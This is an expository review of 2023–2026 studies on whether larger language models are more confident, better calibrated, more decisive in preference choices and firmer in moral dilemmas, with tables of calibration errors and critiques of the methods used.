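Larger models did worse on one of Kissling and colleagues' measures, although the researchers write that larger models do better on all of them. This measure is based on the entropy of a model's answers to the five wordings, with low entropy taken as high confidence. Its calibration error rose with size in all the families above, for example from 0.288 to 0.433 in the Llama assistants. Larger models probably give the same answer to all five wordings more often, and are then counted as certain even when the answer is wrong.

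Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of size and post-training by testing a base model and an assistant at two sizes in each of three families. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters.

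| Calibration error, smaller to larger | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 0.066 to 0.057 | 0.167 to 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 30B | 0.043 to 0.040 | 0.242 to 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 0.062 to 0.103 | 0.421 to 0.245 |

Size made little difference to the calibration of two of the base models, and the larger Gemma base model was less well calibrated than the smaller one. The assistants' calibration errors fell sharply with size in every family, but the $1 - a$ bound could account for much of this drop. Both Gemma assistants were nearly certain of almost every answer. The small one got 58% of the questions right, so complete certainty would have given it an error of about 0.42, almost exactly the measured value. The large one got 74% right, which lowers the maximum to about 0.26, and its error was 0.245.

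### Stated confidence

A user who sees only text can still ask a model how sure it is. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score. The questions came from a school science set and from TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. In the version of TruthfulQA Shen started from, the right option always came first, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing the models.

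The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. The five Qwen2.5 assistants show the consequence:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, school science | 33.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 91.8% |
| Calibration error, school science | 0.497 | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Right, misconceptions | 22.4% | 42.9% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
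| Calibration error, misconceptions | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.129 |

Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards average confidence, which hardly changed. The only exception was from 1.5B to 3B on school science, where calibration worsened even though the 3B model was right more often, because average confidence also rose, from about 88% to about 98%.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. For models with fewer than 2B parameters, the AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. The 14B Qwen model reached 0.63 on misconceptions and 0.66 on school science. A 12B Gemma model answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

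Developers can correct the scores after the fact, but only in part. A method called Platt scaling turns a stated confidence $c$ into a corrected one,

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to answers that researchers have already marked. On school science, this cut the error of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.687 to 0.030. Since $\alpha$ was positive for every model, however, the correction left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, and with it the AUROC. The corrected model is about as confident on average as it should be, but it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

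In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested bigger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Across all questions, the 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult tests, such as law-school logic puzzles, and most were underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever accuracy changes more with difficulty than confidence does.

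The hard-easy effect complicates comparisons across model sizes. The same test is easier for a larger model, so the model's overconfidence will tend to shrink just as it would if the researchers had switched to easier questions. This improvement could disappear on a test hard enough to keep accuracy low at every size.

Michael and colleagues also designed a test where they could calculate the right level of confidence. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, but the actual figure was 10%.

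On this test, the larger of two Llama 3.1 assistants was more overconfident. The 8B model's stated confidence averaged 60% when the actual probability was 48%, and the 70B model's averaged 72% when the actual probability was 54%. Training for reasoning seemed to help much more than size. DeepSeek-V3 was overconfident by 10 points, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters but extra training in reasoning, was overconfident by 3.

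### Medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight assistants on questions about X-rays and other scans, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains an abnormality. The assistants could process images as well as text and had 2 to 38 billion parameters. The researchers estimated confidence from 20 sampled answers to each question.

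| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 points |

From the smaller to the larger LLaVA-NeXT model, confidence rose by 11 points but accuracy rose by only 4, so overconfidence increased. In the third family, InternVL3, the 38B model was less accurate than the 8B model and slightly more overconfident.

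Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between one model size and the next, counting each type of question separately. Calibration improved in 8 and got worse in 7, and on average it got slightly worse. Most of the worsening occurred between the middle size and the largest. Accuracy rose by less than 10 points over the whole range of sizes, so these results support the view that calibration improves with size mainly where accuracy does.

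### Specific answers about unknown people

A speaker who has never heard of someone can still say something true by being vague. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether language models also become vaguer when they lack the facts. They gave sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" to Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared the surprisal of specific endings ("Victoria") with that of generic ones ("a region in his country"). They then replaced the real names with invented ones. A check of the training text found that the invented names hardly ever occurred there, so the models had no facts to recall about them.

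The smaller models preferred generic endings, while the larger ones preferred specific endings even after invented names, where a generic ending was safer. The larger models did this even though they represented the difference between real and invented names more clearly. In every model with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9.

Srinivas and colleagues describe this as a possible sign of overconfidence, but it need not be one in a base model, whose task is to predict text. Writers usually follow "was born in" with a place name, whether or not the reader has heard of the person. A model could correctly predict that some place name will follow while giving each particular place a low probability. But when software samples an ending, the reader sees one definite claim that is probably false. The researchers show the trend only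 in graphs, so its exact size is hard to judge.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

An assistant's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option from the MMLU questions in either the assistant's or the user's part of a conversation. They measured the assistant's confidence that the answer was correct using three methods: the probability of the reply "true", a percentage the assistant was asked to give, and a phrase it was asked to give, from "very low" to "very high".

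All six assistants were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, and all three methods of measuring confidence showed this. The researchers call this ownership bias. On average, the bias raised the probability of "true" by 16 points, the percentages by 18 and the phrases, converted to numbers, by 27. It also appeared in GPT-5.2 and on open-ended questions.

| Extra confidence in "own" answers, in points | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Qwen3, 4B to 30B | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B |
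|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 13.4 to 11.0 | 16.4 to 7.0 | 31.2 to 15.8 |
| Stated percentage | 8.1 to 1.5 | 19.5 to 35.4 | 12.1 to 32.1 |
| Stated phrase | 23.7 to 2.5 | 41.6 to 46.1 | 27.3 to 19.8 |

There is no consistent trend with size, and the result depends on how bias is measured. The bias in token probabilities was smaller in the larger model of every family, but the bias in stated percentages shrank with size in Llama and grew in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

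The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's part of the conversation in turn, so the assistants had not chosen most of these answers. At most one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to no more than 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without any retraining. This result doesn't conflict with assistants' tendency to give up correct answers when a user objects, because an objection gives the model a reason to change its answer, and this test contained no objections.

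### How often leading models guess

Leading developers rarely publish token probabilities, but outsiders can check whether a model answers when it should admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test for this called AA-Omniscience. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is

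$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's articles from late October and November give 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

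A model with a high hallucination rate can still answer many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. These scores and the hallucination rates together imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus had more of the answers but was also much more likely to guess.

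A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The rate can also change quickly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.) Anthropic's rate had risen in an earlier release, by 14 points to 50% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, although the newer model had a better overall score on the test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

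These differences can't be attributed to size. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models either. The developers also differ in how they train models to handle questions the models can't answer. A model can give a definite answer even when its probabilities are spread over many possibilities, so the hallucination rate reflects the model's policy about when to answer at least as much as its confidence.

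## Choices between outcomes

The best-known evidence that scale makes models more decisive comes from questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether receiving a kayak is better than a famous athlete setting a world record. A model's preference can be weak or strong, but there is no accuracy to compare its strength with. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that larger models have firmer and more orderly preferences. Forecasts of AI risk draw on such results because an agent with firm and consistent preferences might act to satisfy them.

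The study provides good evidence that its most capable models had firm preferences. The evidence that preferences become firmer with scale is weaker, because a tendency to pick the first option may have made small models look undecided.

### From forced choices to utilities

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ (written $x \succ y$), prefers $y$ to $x$, or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it also prefers $x$ to $z$. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent. A utility function can represent coherent preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

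The researchers used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive $10" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presented two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter. For each pair, they collected ten answers with $x$ as option A and ten with $y$ as option A, at temperature 1. They estimated the probability that the model prefers $x$ as the share of the 20 answers that chose it. They describe testing 18 open and 5 proprietary models, although an appendix lists 33, all of them assistants.

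With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers tested only 8,965 of them. A program picked these in rounds, favouring outcomes with few comparisons so far and pairs that seemed close in utility.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

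$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and the variances sum to 1, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. Fitting adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. If the fitted utilities also predict choices on pairs left out of the fit, a single ranking describes the model's choices well.

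### Firmer and more orderly preferences

Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome of each pair, averaged over pairs. A 90–10 split in either direction counts as 90%. The researchers also measured how often three outcomes formed a cycle, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the version of the paper published later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

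| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted by the utilities | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Triples that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 coin tosses seldom split exactly ten and ten.

All three measures improved with capability. Across models, capability correlated at 0.87 with average confidence, 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted utilities and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. According to the paper, the cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models, but this can't be true of all the most capable ones, since GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5%.

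Average confidence measures decisiveness, not completeness, though Mazeika and colleagues interpret its rise as a sign of growing completeness. An agent that was indifferent between every two outcomes would have complete and transitive preferences, with the lowest possible confidence. Preferences are incomplete only when an agent can't compare two outcomes at all, and average confidence doesn't distinguish this from indifference. The usual way to distinguish them is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take the money if it becomes $3,050, whereas someone who can't compare the two may remain undecided.

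### Capability is not size

The horizontal axis in the plots of confidence and cycles is a model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU, not its number of parameters. The two are related, but the order of models by score can differ a lot from their order by size. Llama 2 13B scores lower than Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with about a ninth as many parameters. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size but have different scores, and GPT-4o's size is unknown.

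The plots therefore show that assistants with higher test scores are more decisive. Model size, training data and post-training could all contribute to this difference. Comparing models within one family, such as the seven Qwen2.5 assistants from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would show the effect of size more clearly, although the larger models may still have had different post-training.

### A habit that looks like indifference

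Many language models favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring either outcome, but it also makes the model look less decisive. Suppose a habit of picking "A" decides a share $h$ of a model's answers, and its underlying preference decides the rest. If that preference would choose $x$ with probability $p$, the average over the two orders is

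$$c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-h)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Take two models that both prefer $x$ with a probability of 80%, one with a strong habit and one with a weak habit:

| | Habit decides 80% of answers | Habit decides 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses $x$ when it is option A | 96% | 82% |
| Chooses $x$ when it is option B | 16% | 72% |
| Average over both orders | 56% | 77% |
| Margin implied by the average | 0.24 nats | 1.21 nats |

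The second model's margin appears five times as large, although both models have the same preference. If the position of the options affects models' choices less as they become more capable, their average confidence will rise even if none of their preferences get stronger.

Cycles could become rarer and the utilities could fit better for the same reason. With only 20 answers per pair, the first model would choose $x$ in a majority of answers about 70% of the time, tie about 22%, and choose $y$ in a majority about 8%. The second would choose $x$ in a majority over 99% of the time. The first model's recorded preferences would therefore contain more errors, so they would form more cycles and be harder to predict.

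A habit of choosing answers by letter could also lower a model's MMLU score, since that test has lettered options. A model that gets 70% of questions right when it isn't following the habit would score 34% if the habit determined 80% of its answers, and about 66% if it determined 10%. The same habit could therefore lower both a model's MMLU score and its measured confidence, creating a correlation between capability and confidence that has nothing to do with preferences.

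The formula also limits this argument, because $p$ can't exceed 1 and so average confidence can't exceed $1 - h/2$. GPT-4o's 90.3% therefore means that a habit of this kind decided at most about a fifth of its answers, and that its underlying preferences were at least as firm as the measured ones. Models that scored low may have had weak preferences, strong position habits or both, and average confidence alone can't show which. A model that always replied "A" would be easy to spot, though, because it would score exactly 50%, which is lower than random answers would score.

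### Does picking "A" twice mean indifference?

In an appendix on order effects, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks "A" in both orders is expressing indifference in the only way a forced choice allows, so this response should count as a 50–50 preference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but in both orders it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Among pairs where confidence was below 70%, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

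This is good evidence that models fall back on habit when a choice is close. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models grading other models' answers also show the most position bias when the two answers are similar in quality.

But a model may still have a preference when its choices are close to evenly split. Position might shift the log-odds by a constant amount instead of determining a share of the answers. Suppose a model prefers $x$ by 1.39 nats, which corresponds to choosing it 80% of the time without a position effect, and favours whichever option is A by 3 nats. It will choose $x$ 98.8% of the time as option A and 16.6% of the time as option B. The average is 58%, and the model will usually pick "A" in both orders, even though its underlying preference is still 80%. The car example could show true indifference or a mild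 preference outweighed by the position effect, depending on how strong that effect is in GPT-4o.

The appendix also reports that utilities fit much better after averaging over the two orders. We would expect this under either explanation, because averaging removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes. The better fit shows that models have preferences despite the habit, but not that the habit represents indifference.

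The researchers say that order effects become rare in larger models because those models are more confident in one underlying outcome. Their evidence is the plot of average confidence against MMLU score, but that plot would look the same if the decline in order effects were instead raising the measured confidence.

Separate results for the two orders would largely settle the matter. If the position habit determines a share of the answers, as in the first example, that share is the difference between the two percentages (96% minus 16%). If the habit shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities cancels the shift and recovers the 1.39 nats. Researchers could then plot underlying preference and position habit separately against the number of parameters.

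The paper's other robustness checks don't answer this question. Mazeika and colleagues translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced the letters with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. But they published these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, not for the weakest models, where the doubt is greatest. Correlations between utilities are also a poor measure of how confident a model is.

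Two further findings don't involve a choice between letters. Probes fitted to a model's activations while it read a single outcome predicted its preferences well in Llama 3.3 70B, but barely better than chance in small models. More capable models also more often gave their highest-utility option when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models did so more than 60% of the time. Both findings make it less likely that position habits explain the whole trend. But they aren't fully independent of those habits, because the utilities still came from the forced choices, and errors in a small model's utilities would make both of its results look worse.

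### Do labels matter less to larger models?

Some older evidence suggests that superficial features of a prompt influence larger models less. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, tested 19 models, from under 100 million to over 10 billion parameters. Their prompts described options A1, A2 and A3, worth 5, 10 and 20 points in varying order. The researchers measured the probability each model gave the word "best" after "A1 is", "A2 is" and "A3 is". Larger models tended to give "best" a higher probability after options worth more points, and the option's label tended to affect that probability less.

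The relationship between size and label sensitivity was weak, with a correlation of 0.39. With 19 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In copies of the models with random parts of the network switched off, the correlation was 0.06. Roberts and colleagues also varied labels and positions separately. *Utility Engineering* always lists option A first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position.

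Recent models may have less position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when items appeared in random order, position bias was low in most of the language models tested and higher in people. If the small models of early 2025 had much stronger position bias than current models, that difference probably explains part of the measured rise in confidence. Estimating how large a part would require the small models' results for each order.

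### Newer models and neutral answers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. Fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so a small model's preferences can be as orderly as those of a far larger one. This measure covers only how often the utilities predict which option a model chooses, so larger models could still have wider margins between the options. The paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so firm answers to these questions may be a poor guide to what a model does in other tasks.

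The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* is about the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

*Utility Engineering* calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility to GPT-4o as one life in another, and concluded that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

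A weak preference can produce an exchange rate this extreme. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 for both countries and the constants $b$ differ by 0.23. The exchange rate is then $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about 10 to 1. But if the two variances add to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The curves are so flat here that it takes many more lives to make up for a small difference in utility.

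Forced choices also leave out the answer that all lives are equally valuable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this matters by asking for ratings of the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and a four-point scale without one. Scores were more uniform across countries on the five-point scale, while a ranking of countries appeared on the four-point scale. An indifferent model should have produced no ranking on either scale, so the four-point scale probably revealed slight leanings that the neutral option had hidden. This agrees with the calculation above, where the direction was consistent but the margin was very small. The format of the question therefore affects how decisive a model looks.

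The context of a question also matters. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the questions followed long software logs, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment contexts, so a preference can be firm in one context but not in general.

### Recommended destinations

The choices in *Utility Engineering* always had two options, and many were easy for any model that understood them, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open models a much longer list of more similar options. They described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports, and asked the model to write out a probability for each destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. For three sizes of Llama, with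 departures from Indianapolis in the first three rows, they found:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations in one reply | 29 | 19 | 30 |
| Different destinations in 20 replies | 100 | 32 | 54 |
| Replies until few new destinations appeared | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Probability of the top destination | 9.0% | 17.1% | 17.4% |

The 70B model chose among fewer destinations than either the 8B or the 405B model, so by this measure decisiveness does not rise steadily with scale. The probability of the top destination, however, rises from 8B to 70B and then levels off. The two measures disagree because the 405B model's additional destinations are unlikely ones, which a count weights as heavily as the top destination.

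The evidence for a reversal is weak. The counts by model size cover only one departure airport, and the 70B model's count ranged from 32 to 43 destinations across the four airports tested. The 70B model was also Llama 3.3, while the only 405B Llama is from the earlier 3.1 release, so different post-training might explain why their counts differ. The probabilities are the models' stated confidence rather than the probabilities they computed.

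The models also often favoured different destinations. The 70B and 405B models had the same top destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles, even though they were similarly decisive, giving their top destinations almost the same probability. The 8B and 70B models agreed for only 5%. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities over 500 outcomes became more alike as the models became more capable. The options being compared may explain the difference, because capable models can agree that an asteroid strike is worse than a kayak and still have different favourites among 300 airports.

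## Adherence to moral rules

Researchers test how firmly a language model keeps a moral rule such as "do not kill" by describing a dilemma, offering one action that keeps the rule and one that breaks it, and sampling many answers. Newer and larger assistants tend to choose the same action more consistently than older and smaller ones. But size explains less of this trend than it first appears to, and even a consistent choice can reverse when the dilemma is described differently.

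### Early models and ambiguous dilemmas

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a set of scenarios called MoralChoice. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of speeding up. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The scenarios test adherence to ten rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

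A model's answer can depend on how a researcher words the question and which action comes first. Scherrer and colleagues therefore used three wordings and two orders, which gives six forms of each question. For the ambiguous scenarios they sampled ten answers per form at temperature 1 and counted how often the model chose each action. If $p_z(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under form $z$, the marginal action likelihood is the average over the six forms:

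$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} p_z(a)$$

Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, all large for their families, were much more decisive in the ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy there was about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The seven were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, two Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5 XL.

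Size alone doesn't explain this result. Outside estimates put OpenAI's text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 all above 100 billion parameters, but only text-davinci-003 was among the decisive models. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the decisive models a leaning that carried over to ambiguous cases. Flan-T5 XL doesn't fit this explanation either, because its developers fine-tuned it only on collections of academic tasks.

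### Undecided or inconsistent?

A marginal action likelihood of 50% can come from a model that is undecided however a researcher asks the question, or from one that is certain of opposite answers under different forms. Entropy can separate the two. The entropy of the averaged answer is exactly the sum of two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_z \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

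The first term measures how undecided the model is when the form stays the same, and the second measures how much its answers differ between forms. A model that always picks the first action has a first term of zero, but its averaged answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss.

Six of the smallest models in the survey looked unusually uncertain even in the clear scenarios. Three of them, OpenAI models with an estimated 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, were fairly certain under any one form of a question but gave conflicting answers when the order or wording changed. The other three, from Google and the research group BigScience, were consistent across forms but uncertain under each.

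The worry about position habits in *Utility Engineering* also applies here, so any rise in measured decisiveness with size may partly reflect greater consistency.

### Newer models on the same dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 newer assistants, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on the ambiguous scenarios. They selected 302 dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks the rule. As before, they used six forms of each dilemma and ten answers per form, for 60 answers per dilemma. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where a model had that option.

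For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%. Newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to keep the rules more than older ones. Most models were also decisive about individual dilemmas, choosing the rule-breaking action almost always in some and almost never in others. Llama 2 7B, an older model, often fell in between, whereas Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 rarely did.

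Sauter and Schirmer found that larger models were more decisive in dilemmas but not noticeably more likely to follow the rules. They measured indecision by boundary mass, the share of dilemmas in which a model's marginal action likelihood is between 40% and 60%. Boundary mass averaged 17.0% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 6.5% for those with more than 100 billion. The average probability of breaking the rule was almost the same in the two groups, at 44.7% and 42.8%.

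### Size or training?

The comparison by size is weak, because it includes 11 models below 10 billion parameters, two between 10 and 100 billion, and two above that. The two largest are successive versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the seven closed models have no published size. Sauter and Schirmer also report averages by the amount of training text, which makes it possible to split up the small models:

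| Models | Dilemmas between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|
| All 11 models under 10B | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek LLM (7B each, under 5 trillion tokens) | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B (over 36 trillion tokens) | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 (671B each) | 6.5% |
| Seven closed models | 5.8% |

The two Qwen3 models were as decisive as models roughly a hundred times their size. They are newer than the three 7B models in the second row, were trained on far more text, and had different post-training. Size can't explain the gap between the two rows, but any of these differences could.

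Some of the apparent indecision of Llama 2 7B, an older model, may be unwillingness to answer. It refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, and when a model gives no usable answer to any of the ten requests in one form, Sauter and Schirmer record 50% for that form.

Post-training clearly affects how decisive models of the same size are. Mistral 7B Instruct, Zephyr and OpenHermes all started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, but Zephyr and OpenHermes had fewer near-even dilemmas than Mistral 7B Instruct. Only Zephyr's developers used preference training, so the choice of example responses can also make a model more decisive.

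Size may still have an effect of its own. Sauter and Schirmer report that answers became more polarised with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but most of their comparisons also involve a newer release. The best-controlled comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which belong to the same generation and were trained on about the same amount of text. But post-training could have affected the two models differently, and Sauter and Schirmer did not test the base versions.

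### Adding a reason to break the rule

Sauter and Schirmer mainly wanted to know whether these preferences hold when the circumstances change. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma with the help of GPT-4o:

- The first spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang.
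- The second describes suffering vividly, in this case the hostages' terrified screams.
- The third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family".

The two actions stay the same, and the researchers measure how much the probability of breaking the rule changes. Nearly every model became more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

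They then tested whether models that usually keep the rules are harder to move. For each variation, they fitted a line across the 22 models,

$$P_{\text{var}} = a\,P_{\text{base}} + b$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is a model's average probability of breaking the rule in the plain dilemmas and $P_{\text{var}}$ is its average in the changed ones. If $a$ is 1, every model moves by the same amount, $b$. If rule-keeping models resisted the added reasons, $a$ would be greater than 1.

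| | Slope $a$ (95% interval) | Intercept $b$ | Shift from 30% | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1.07 (0.86 to 1.28) | 0.07 | 9.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Emotion | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) | 0.12 | 8.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Close relationships | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.04) | 0.10 | 6.7 points | 4.5 points |

The last two columns show what the fitted lines predict for a model that usually keeps the rules and for one that breaks them half the time. All three intervals include 1, so there is no good evidence that the first model is firmer. For emotion and relationships, the estimates suggest that it moves slightly more.

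This result is about rule-keeping, which differs from decisiveness. A model with an average of 50% might be undecided about every dilemma, or certain to break the rule in half of them and keep it in the rest. Sauter and Schirmer address decisiveness more directly by comparing each model's boundary mass with how often its preferred action changed. Models with fewer near-even dilemmas generally reversed fewer of their choices, as expected, because a small shift can push a near-even choice past 50%. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive in the plain dilemmas and still reversed many choices when the researchers added benefits or emotion. A decisive answer to one version of a dilemma is therefore weak evidence that the model will choose the same action in another.

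The paper describes parameter count as a driver of context sensitivity on the basis of a correlational analysis. It gives no correlation coefficient, only averages for the three size groups:

| Average shift towards breaking the rule | Under 10B (11 models) | 10B to 100B (2 models) | Over 100B (2 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 10.8 points | 12.1 points | 11.7 points |
| Emotion | 4.6 points | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
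| Close relationships | 3.1 points | 8.3 points | 10.7 points |

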